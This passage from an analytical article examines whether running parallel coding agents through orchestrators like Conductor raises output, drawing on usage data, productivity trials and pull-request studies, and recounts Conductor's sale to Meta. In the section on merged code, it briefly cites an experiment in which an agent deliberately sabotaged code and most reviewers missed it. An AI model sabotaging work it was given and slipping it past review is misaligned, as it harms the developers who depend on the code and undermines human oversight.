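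The free Mac app that made Conductor popular was much easier to replace. It may still have been the most pleasant of the six to use, which a table can't show. Developers had the best reason to choose it if they worked on a Mac, switched regularly between Claude Code and Codex, and reviewed enough pull requests for a better review interface to save them time.

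## Whether running several agents at once gets more work finished

Conductor and its rivals are built on the assumption that a developer gets more done with several agents than with one. Supporters say the agent is the slow part, so while one spends half an hour on a recipe site's search box, two others could be working on dark mode and sorting. Sceptics say the slow part is the developer, who has to explain every task and check every result however many agents are running.

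The arguments for and against running several agents at once began with personal experience. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* reports that the Anthropic engineer Sid Bidasaria said at the end of an interview that he'd had a few agents running throughout it, and that this made him more productive. Addy Osmani answers in *Your parallel Agent limit* that "More agents running doesn't mean more of you available." The programmer Simon Willison has written about embracing parallel agents, but Osmani also reports him saying that anyone who runs four of them will be worn out for the day by 11 in the morning, though such a morning can still be productive.

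### A model of agents and attention

A simple model with invented numbers extends the rough arithmetic about Hyatt's plate spinning and shows where each side is right. Suppose that for each task, an agent works alone for A minutes and the person spends H minutes writing the instructions and reviewing the result. The agent waits during those H minutes, and the person can deal with only one agent at a time.

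One agent then finishes a task every A + H minutes. With N agents, output is N times as high until the person runs out of time, which happens at one task every H minutes:

```text
tasks per minute = the smaller of  N / (A + H)  and  1 / H
```

The two are equal when N is 1 + A/H, and agents beyond that number don't increase the number of tasks finished. If A is 30 and H is 10, the limit is four agents. One agent finishes 1.5 tasks an hour, and four finish 6, which keeps the person busy for the whole hour. Ten agents also finish 6, with about six of them waiting for attention at any moment.

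Adding agents gets more work finished, as supporters say, until the person supervising them has no attention left for more tasks. Beyond that limit, the sceptics are right that more agents don't help. If each task takes 10 minutes of attention, the person can handle 6 an hour. If switching between tasks raises that to 15 minutes, the person can handle only 4 an hour, and three agents are enough to reach that limit. Rejected work also takes up attention. If the person handles 6 tasks an hour but throws away a third of the results, only 4 count as finished.

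| Agents | Tasks an hour, H = 10 | Switching raises H to 15 | H = 10, a third rejected | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The first row leaves H at 10 throughout because a person with one agent has nothing to switch between. Rejections reduce that person's output too, so at the same rejection rate, four agents still finish four times as much as one. Rejections weaken the case for parallel work only if people reject a larger share of the work when they run several agents, perhaps because they wrote the instructions in a hurry.

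Agents also don't finish at regular intervals. Sometimes all four are working and the person has nothing to review, and sometimes three finish together. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (with an exponential distribution, a common assumption in the study of queues), four agents finish about 4.8 tasks an hour. Six finish about 5.7, so one or two spare agents are useful.

Running too many agents can reduce output, though. Xu and colleagues found merge conflicts in about a fifth of pairs of simultaneous pull requests from the same kind of agent. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of agents, since a batch of four tasks contains six pairs and a batch of ten contains 45. If each conflict takes five minutes to resolve, output falls to about 5.2 tasks an hour with batches of four and 4.1 with batches of ten. A developer who chooses the tasks carefully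 should do better than that.

Better models could raise or lower the limit. If an agent does the same task in 10 minutes instead of 30, a single agent finishes 3 tasks an hour and two are enough to fill the person's time. If people use the better model for bigger tasks, A goes up and the person can run more agents, as long as reviews don't also take longer.

Much of the disagreement is about that condition. *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. The earlier estimate of thirteen agents was based on ten minutes of checking for every two hours of work, which is enough to read 300 lines at 30 lines a minute. If the agent has written 3,000 lines, reading them takes 100 minutes, and the limit falls to about two agents. The number of agents a person can use therefore depends heavily on how much code they are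 willing to leave unread.

### How many agents people keep busy

Most people in the largest set of usage data weren't near any such limit. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analyses 30 days of Claude Code activity, in which 84% of users never had more than two sessions active at once, 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more. Only 6.1% of all active time involved more than one agent. Even users who had reached four spent over 80% of their time with one.

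Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineers' work, thinks attention is the main reason. It says people prompt one agent, wait, and move to the next, so the agents end up working one at a time. The data also fit other explanations, such as a shortage of suitable tasks or a limited budget. The data exclude agents from other makers and any subagents inside a session.

Jellyfish also found that people who ran several agents were more productive, but its comparison can't show that the agents were the cause, because it is mostly between people who use Claude Code for their work and people who had only tried it briefly. The typical user who reached four agents was active for 32.5 hours in the month and made 69.5 commits, while the typical single-agent user was active for 0.7 hours and made none.

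People who regularly use parallel agents usually run only a few at once. The 14 people interviewed for *ParallelPilot* in June 2026 worked in a Microsoft research organization and had all run several sessions at once at least ten times. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding this way, nearly as much as with a single agent.

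Participants usually started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, which fits the supporters' argument. But managing the extra agents soon filled the waiting time. One person with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Another said that reconciling overlapping tasks in one repository had taken longer than doing them in sequence would have. The one participant who ran many more agents gave small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions, which is the kind of work that needs the least attention per agent.

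OpenAI's researchers have gone furthest in using agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August their agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the people. OpenAI has also reported that the heaviest 1% of its internal Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires several agents running at once.

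Those figures count hours of running time, so an hour an agent spends making no progress counts the same as an hour it spends fixing a bug. They also come from a company that makes a coding agent and doesn't have to buy its own product. The median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI a day at API prices, as much as a year of Conductor Pro costs. Many developers would run out of money before they had more agents than they could keep track of.

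OpenAI's data do support the sceptics on one point, which is that long tasks often need a person's help partway through. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, and an agent that needs help overnight will wait until morning.

### Timing people who do two things at once

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of AI coding tools, but it didn't test parallel agents. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The data are from February to June 2025, so they are weak evidence about current tools.

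METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that even these numbers are unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

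Parallel agents also made task times harder to measure, because participants had to record how long each task took but some did other work while an agent was busy. Suppose the recipe site's developer spends five minutes giving instructions for search and then five for sorting, each agent works for half an hour, and each review takes five minutes. Each task takes 40 minutes from start to finish, for a total of 80, but the developer is done with both after 45 minutes and has given them only 20 minutes of attention. The result of a trial that records time per task could depend on which of these numbers is used.

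A second METR (2026) study avoided some of this by counting only the time when people were typing. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff in January 2026. Each ten-minute window in which a person sent at least one message counts once, however many agents they were using. An AI model then estimates how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work by hand.

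By this measure, the seven people's time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This pattern suggests that running more agents in parallel may save more time. According to the study, METR's earlier design, with one task at a time, may understate what AI can do for people who work in parallel.

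But with only seven people, one unusual colleague can skew the results. The factors are also too high as estimates of productivity, as the author says. The AI judge's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's, and people with agents do work they would otherwise have skipped, which raises the factors even if nobody needed it. In a sample of eight pull requests, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

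Epoch AI used a similar method on the 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours by hand. That much output in a day is hard to imagine without agents, but the pull requests don't show whether the contributor used one fast agent or several.

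METR has since tried a cleaner design. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, every participant had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same program, which trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group got as far in about 4.4 hours as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

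The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show what a second or third agent adds. But its unit, active human hours, is the right one for that question, because sceptics say those hours are the scarce resource. A trial that gave everyone the same eight hours, with some people using one agent and others four, would come close to settling the argument.

### What a dashboard changed

The experiment in *ParallelPilot* comes closer to testing an app like Conductor. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects of six tickets each, one project with the new tool and one with GitHub Copilot alone. They had 20 minutes per project and could run as many agents as they liked with either method. The researchers varied the order of the projects and methods.

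The developers finished an average of 5.69 of the six tickets with ParallelPilot, compared with 4.19 without it, and completed 63% more tickets per minute. They also had more agents running at their busiest moment, 3.25 compared with 2.31, and said keeping track of the agents took much less effort.

In the model's terms, the tool lowered H. That supports part of the sceptics' diagnosis, because saving attention wouldn't have helped so much if the agents' speed had been the only limit. It also supports the view of Conductor's founders that better software can let a person manage more agents. But besides displaying the agents, ParallelPilot plans the work first and warns the developer when two tickets will change the same file, and the researchers didn't test these parts separately. People who gained most from the planning side tended to finish more tickets, while gains from the monitoring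 side were associated with feeling more efficient.

The developers also didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything, which is where sceptics expect problems. Participants felt no more in control of the agents than before, and one noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" without inspecting the work. If a dashboard saves attention partly by encouraging people to look less closely, some of the 63% may later be offset by bugs.

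The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer of 2026. That makes this one of the more recent experiments, though OpenAI has released stronger models since. None of the participants used Conductor. METR's trials didn't test it either, and Jellyfish mentions it only in passing.

### From finished code to merged code

Agents' code is of little use to a project until somebody merges it. Studies of thousands of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub show less favorable results than the figures for speed. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), maintainers of popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. Pull requests made with Claude Code also had a lower acceptance rate than ones the same developers had written themselves for the same projects, so the developers' experience can't fully explain the gap.

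Acceptance rates can still be high. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of agent-assisted pull requests. Of those merged, 54.9% needed no further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted. In the model with four agents, an acceptance rate of 83.8% would reduce 6 tasks an hour to about 5. The merged pull requests that did need changes would reduce it further, because someone has to request the changes and review the code again.

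Bigger changes did worse, whichever agent wrote them. Giving agents longer tasks may therefore not help people manage more of them as much as hoped. If an agent works alone for three hours and the maintainer then rejects the result, the agent needed little attention but produced no accepted work.

Whether a pull request is accepted or rejected isn't a very good measure of its quality. Maintainers often abandon a pull request or close it as a duplicate, which may have nothing to do with the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a study of 717 closed agent pull requests in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. It also cites an examination of 1,210 merged bug fixes, in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

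One reason might be a lack of review. In the early data behind *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), more than half of agents' pull requests got no review at all. By February 2026 that share had dropped to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, about 14%. Agents' pull requests were also merged faster than people's in every month. They may have been simpler, or reviewers may have been less careful with them, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

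Even a person who does review the code may miss something important. *ParallelPilot* cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had deliberately sabotaged the code. Most of them had barely reviewed it. Anyone can run more agents by cutting each review from ten minutes to two, and for a while this will look like a fivefold gain in finished work.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, tickets and calendar entries. Because the firms started using AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare how work changed at a firm after it adopted agents with how it changed over the same period at firms that hadn't yet done so.

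Agents made coding more productive, but the increase in finished software was smaller. Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much.

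The findings of longer reviews in firms and quick merges on GitHub could both be accurate. The GitHub figure covers only merged pull requests. Many of these come from projects where the developer running the agent can also approve the result, while a company usually wants a second person to read the code.

The simple model leaves out that second person. Suppose the recipe site grows into a business with two developers, and one of them quadruples their output by running four agents and opens six pull requests an hour. If each takes ten minutes to review properly, the other developer has to spend the whole hour reviewing and has no time left to write software.

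Chen and Stratton studied whether firms used agents, so their results don't show how much worse the queue gets when each developer runs several. The first version of their paper also dates from January 2026, so at least some of the data come from older agents whose work may have needed more correction. But adding agents won't help much if the delay comes later in the process, so Conductor's diff viewer and Checks tab matter more than the ability to open many workspaces.

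Many studies of pull requests, including the work on merge conflicts, have the same problem with age. Xu and colleagues also found that 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's in the same project. Many agents were already working side by side then, though not necessarily under one person's supervision.

### Several agents on one task

So far, each agent has had its own task, as Conductor recommends. Dark mode and search don't depend on each other, so a delay in one doesn't hold up the other.

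It's much harder to finish a single large task sooner by dividing it among several agents. Suppose three agents are adding user accounts to the recipe site, with a login page and a page of favourite recipes. One agent has to decide how the site stores a user before the other two can work reliably. They can wait, which loses the time that parallel work was meant to save, or guess and risk having to start again.

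*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agents worked for two weeks in early 2026, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build a working version of Linux.

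Each agent had its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it wrote a small file with the task's name, and if two agents chose the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. This worked well at first, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and every agent could work on a different one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. Compiling it was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The 16 agents made no more progress than one would have.

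Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the test. The new version used an established compiler, GCC, for most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler for a random selection of the rest. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection. This let the agents split up the work, each looking for different bugs in different files.

The project shows how far agents can get with very little human review, but it doesn't show that this saves attention overall. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment rather than reading 2,000 results. He writes that the tests have to be nearly perfect or Claude will solve the wrong problem. A compiler suits this approach unusually well because excellent compiler tests already exist, whereas there are no ready-made tests for whether a recipe site's search box is pleasant to use.

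Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who thought the compiler resembled "a competent textbook implementation". But the programs it compiled ran slowly, and towards the end of the project new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini didn't report a run with one agent, so we can't calculate how much time the other 15 saved. The agents used Opus 4.6, the older of the two models in METR's November pilot, and a current model might have done better on the kernel.

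Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, did make that comparison. They treat the division of a project among agents as a trade-off between two costs:

```text
T = W + α × C
```

W is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. C is the overhead of passing information between agents whose files depend on each other, and α sets how heavily that overhead counts. Giving everything to one agent reduces C to zero but makes W as long as possible. W is shorter if every file goes to a different agent, but C becomes very large. T is lowest when closely connected files go to the same agent and the rest are separated.

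Co-Coder, a system built to find such divisions, was tested on 28 software projects that agents had to write from a description. On the harder set, with about 12 files per project, it finished 2.1 times as fast as a single agent working through the files in order. It also cost 35% less, and its test pass rate was 14 percentage points higher. The benefit was largest in projects whose files depended on each other most.

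Cruder ways of dividing the work did less well. A system that simply assigned files to parallel agents was 1.56 times as fast on those projects but cost 60% more. Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest, but their code passed fewer tests than the single agent's.

These gains fall well short of one extra task for each extra agent, and they depend on a good plan. The gain was also small in the earlier experiments with worktrees, where teams of agents beat a single agent by about six percentage points. Someone using Conductor for a large feature has to do Co-Coder's job of dividing the work by hand, or ask an agent to propose a division.

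## The sale to Meta and whether an independent app can last

News of Conductor's sale to Meta came out on 4 November 2026, less than sixteen months after the app's release. Axios reported it first, according to Dina, and Holtz confirmed it on X and on the company's website. Meta confirmed it to TechCrunch but declined to comment further and didn't disclose the price.

The team was moving to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the part of Meta that develops its AI models. Holtz said they would work there with Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, who used to run GitHub. Ten people, including both founders, signed Conductor's announcement.

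The company probably wasn't about to run out of money. It had announced its $22 million Series A only seven months earlier. If ten people cost $500,000 each a year, including offices and equipment, the money would last more than four years. The cost of Conductor Cloud's servers would shorten this, because subscriptions included computing time, but Cloud had been running for only three months.

Without knowing the price, it's hard to tell whether the founders sold from a strong position. If the Series A investors got a fifth of the company for their $22 million, they valued it at $110 million, and a sale for $1 billion would have been a great success. If Meta paid only $80 million, the founders might have stopped believing they could build the "massive" company they described on their hiring page, or they might have cared more about working at Meta than about the price.

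### Sixteen days to leave Conductor Cloud

The announcement came with a timetable for closing the app:

| Date | Plan on 4 November |
|---|---|
| 4 November | New users can't sign up or download the app. Free users can't upgrade, but Pro users keep the paid features for free. |
| 13 November | Cloud becomes read-only. Users can read old chats and export data but can't send messages. Active subscribers get a refund. |
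| 20 November | Cloud shuts down, and the company starts deleting its data. |
| Until early 2027 | The Mac app gets new models and critical bug fixes. |
| Early 2027 | The Mac app starts to wind down, and the company deletes the remaining user data when it closes. |

A developer with the recipe site in Cloud would have had nine days to finish the search task there. Anything the agent had already pushed to GitHub was safe. To keep the chats and any unpushed changes, the developer had to export them or transfer the workspace to the Mac.

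Cloud customers who moved to the Mac would have lost most of what they were paying for, including isolation, shared chats and the routine that investigates faults visitors report.

Cloud was 14 weeks old at the time, and the iPhone app was less than five weeks old. A team that had spent October writing install scripts and connecting its own tools to the API would have lost most of that work, and a subscription refund wouldn't have covered its engineers' time.

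People who used only the Mac app had several months to find a replacement. Holtz hoped to give them "something new" by early 2027, but he didn't say what it would do or whether it would run other companies' agents.

### The company changes its mind

Conductor then cancelled the shutdown. The company added two sentences to its release note of 4 November: "Conductor isn't shutting down. Conductor is back." The update has no date and gives no reason.

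The reversal probably came after 11 November, perhaps only a day or two before Cloud was due to become read-only. Releasebot's *Conductor Release Notes* (2026), a copy made on that date by a service that tracks software updates, has the original note without those sentences. It includes the 9 November release, in which the company repaired a link in the banner warning Cloud users about the shutdown, but not version 0.94.2, in which the company removed the banner.

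On 25 November, five days after the planned closing date, Conductor's home page still advertised Cloud and invited visitors to "Get Conductor". By early December, Conductor had changed its website banner from "Conductor is joining Meta" to "Building Conductor at Meta". The new wording suggests that the team plans to continue developing the app, rather than just keep it running until a successor is ready.

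The early news reports are therefore out of date. Dina's article of 6 November and Cornelißen's (2026) *Meta und OpenAI kaufen Coding-Agent-Startups*, published the day before, both give the original timetable, in which Cloud closes on 20 November.

The two added sentences seem to cover both Cloud and the Mac app. They don't specify how much Cloud will cost under Meta or how long Meta will pay for its servers. A company that cancels a product and restores it within weeks could cancel it again, so a team that depends on Cloud would be wise to export its data regularly.

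### What Meta may have wanted

Holtz presented the sale as a way to build something bigger. He wrote that the team had "some big, crazy plans for the next interface" and that people who liked Conductor would love what was coming. By his account, the founders are pursuing the same goal as before, now inside Meta.

This may well be true, since Meta can give a team of ten far more computing power than two venture capital firms can. But founders nearly always describe a sale this way, and nobody can check the claim until the new product exists.

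A simpler explanation is that Meta was late to coding agents and wanted people who had already built a popular tool for them. Meta released its own agent, Muse Code, in August 2026, about a year after Conductor started running Claude Code. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) debuts first AI coding agent*, relaying a CNBC report, describes Muse Code as an attempt to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. The title of The Information's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, from the same month, implies that Meta was behind.

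Conductor's team worked fast, with 186 entries in its release list between 18 July 2025 and 30 July 2026, or about one every two days. Many were small fixes, but the team also added three more agents, checkpoints, a diff viewer and a cloud service in that time.

The original timetable fits this explanation. If Meta had mainly wanted the app, it would hardly have closed the paid part within sixteen days and stopped new users from downloading the rest. Meta had also hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helped people create their own agents. Its founders and staff joined the same lab in March to work on agents, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026).

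Meta could have employed Conductor's team without keeping the app, so the reversal suggests that it wanted, or came to want, more than the team. Perhaps it decided that closing Conductor would annoy too many developers, whom Axios called the most important power users of AI. It may also have seen that an app where people already run Claude Code and Codex is a good place to offer them Muse Code.

Muse Code would probably benefit from the exposure. Cornelißen says it has more than 10 million users, but Dina gives that figure for Meta's general assistant, which is also called Muse. Cornelißen seems to have confused the two. Cornelißen also dates Conductor's launch to summer 2026, a year too late.

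Conductor could also help Meta learn which agents developers prefer, because the app records which model is used when someone sends a message. The company wrote in the announcement that it had never sold users' data or trained models on it, and still wouldn't. Meta could count how many people choose Claude over Muse Code without breaking either promise.

### Pierre, Ona, Cursor and the apps still independent

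On 4 November, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code. It also plans to buy Ona, which provides cloud machines for coding agents, and Cursor has changed owner too. These deals made it easy to believe that small companies in this business can't stay independent.

More such sales seem likely. An agent maker can copy an orchestrator's best features, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, and it decides what its subscribers pay when they use another company's app. It can also give its own app away because it earns money from the agents, while an independent company has to persuade people to pay for an app on top of the agents.

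But the companies in these deals had different businesses. Cornelißen argues that Meta and OpenAI were both buying a solution to the same problem, the lack of infrastructure for running several agents at once. This describes Conductor better than Pierre, which stores code. Any company whose agents write a lot of code needs storage, whether or not developers want a separate app for supervising the agents. Cursor sells its own agent, so it competed with Anthropic and OpenAI much more directly than Conductor did.

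Conductor may have used Pierre's software to display code changes, since it named its release of 17 February 2026 "Sonnet 4.6, Pierre Diffs". If it still does, an app owned by Meta relies on a company that OpenAI is buying. Conductor wasn't self-sufficient before the sale either, because it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for its agents and on Vercel for its cloud machines.

Sales also get more attention than products that simply stay in business. Superset, Paseo, Termic, Orca and Nimbalyst all still appear to be independent, so Conductor seems to be the only one of these six orchestrators that has been sold. Six young products are too few to estimate the chances of any one of them, though, and some of the other five could close or be for sale by next summer.

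An open-source project like Paseo or Termic can survive on one person's time, whereas Conductor had taken money from investors who hoped for a very large return. A small, steady profit might not have satisfied those investors, even if users were happy with the app.

Conductor's two founders chose to join Meta even though they had a popular app, well-known investors and probably enough money for several years. Their choice is evidence against their own forecast that Conductor could become a massive company by itself, but how strong that evidence is depends on sales figures they never published. If 2,000 customers had subscribed and most had stayed, the founders probably could have chosen to remain independent, but if most had cancelled after a month, selling may have been their best option.

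### Whether Conductor will keep running rivals' agents

Conductor now belongs to Meta, which has its own coding agent. A developer who chose Conductor over Claude's desktop app because it didn't favour one company's agent has lost that reason, unless Meta treats the agents equally.

So far Conductor has kept supporting other companies' agents. The release that announced the sale also added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and five days later the app added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On 25 November, the home page named only Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. By 5 December, Conductor's guide to a first workspace also listed Meta's Muse Code and Google's Antigravity. Meta could have added only its own agent, so the support for Google's is a good sign.

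But this is only a month's evidence, and Meta's interests could change. Many people use Conductor because it runs agents from several companies. If Meta removed Claude Code, they could switch to a free alternative within a day, and Meta would lose the developers it wanted to reach. That risk gives Meta a reason to keep rival agents as long as most users prefer them to Muse Code. Meta will have less to lose by removing them if Muse Code improves.

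Meta could also favour Muse Code without removing anything. It could make Muse Code the default for new users, give it new features such as checkpoints before the other agents get them, or include free use of it in a subscription. Or it could be slower to update the bundled copies of the other agents. Claude Code would then gradually fall behind inside Conductor, and users might blame Anthropic.

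Whether the app can last also depends on Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI made its sign-in agreement with a small start-up, and five weeks later that start-up belonged to Meta, a competitor. In a similar situation in June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, an AI code editor, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company.

Windsurf, however, bought access to Claude from Anthropic and passed it on to its customers. Conductor's users bring their own accounts, so if Anthropic blocked the app, it would be turning away people who already pay it. Anthropic could more easily make Claude more expensive to use in other companies' apps, much as the separate credit for SDK use did for simion.

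Some employers may object to the new owner even if Conductor keeps supporting every agent. Google and Amazon, which both had engineers using Conductor in March, compete with Meta in AI. They may accept local workspaces but not want their code and chats stored in a cloud service that Meta owns.

Leaving Conductor is fairly easy for someone who uses only the Mac app. The recipe site's code is in an ordinary Git repository, so the developer would only have to adapt a few scripts and get used to a different interface. A team on Cloud would also have to replace its routines, API scripts and shared chats, so it has good reason to ask Meta for a written commitment before creating more of them.
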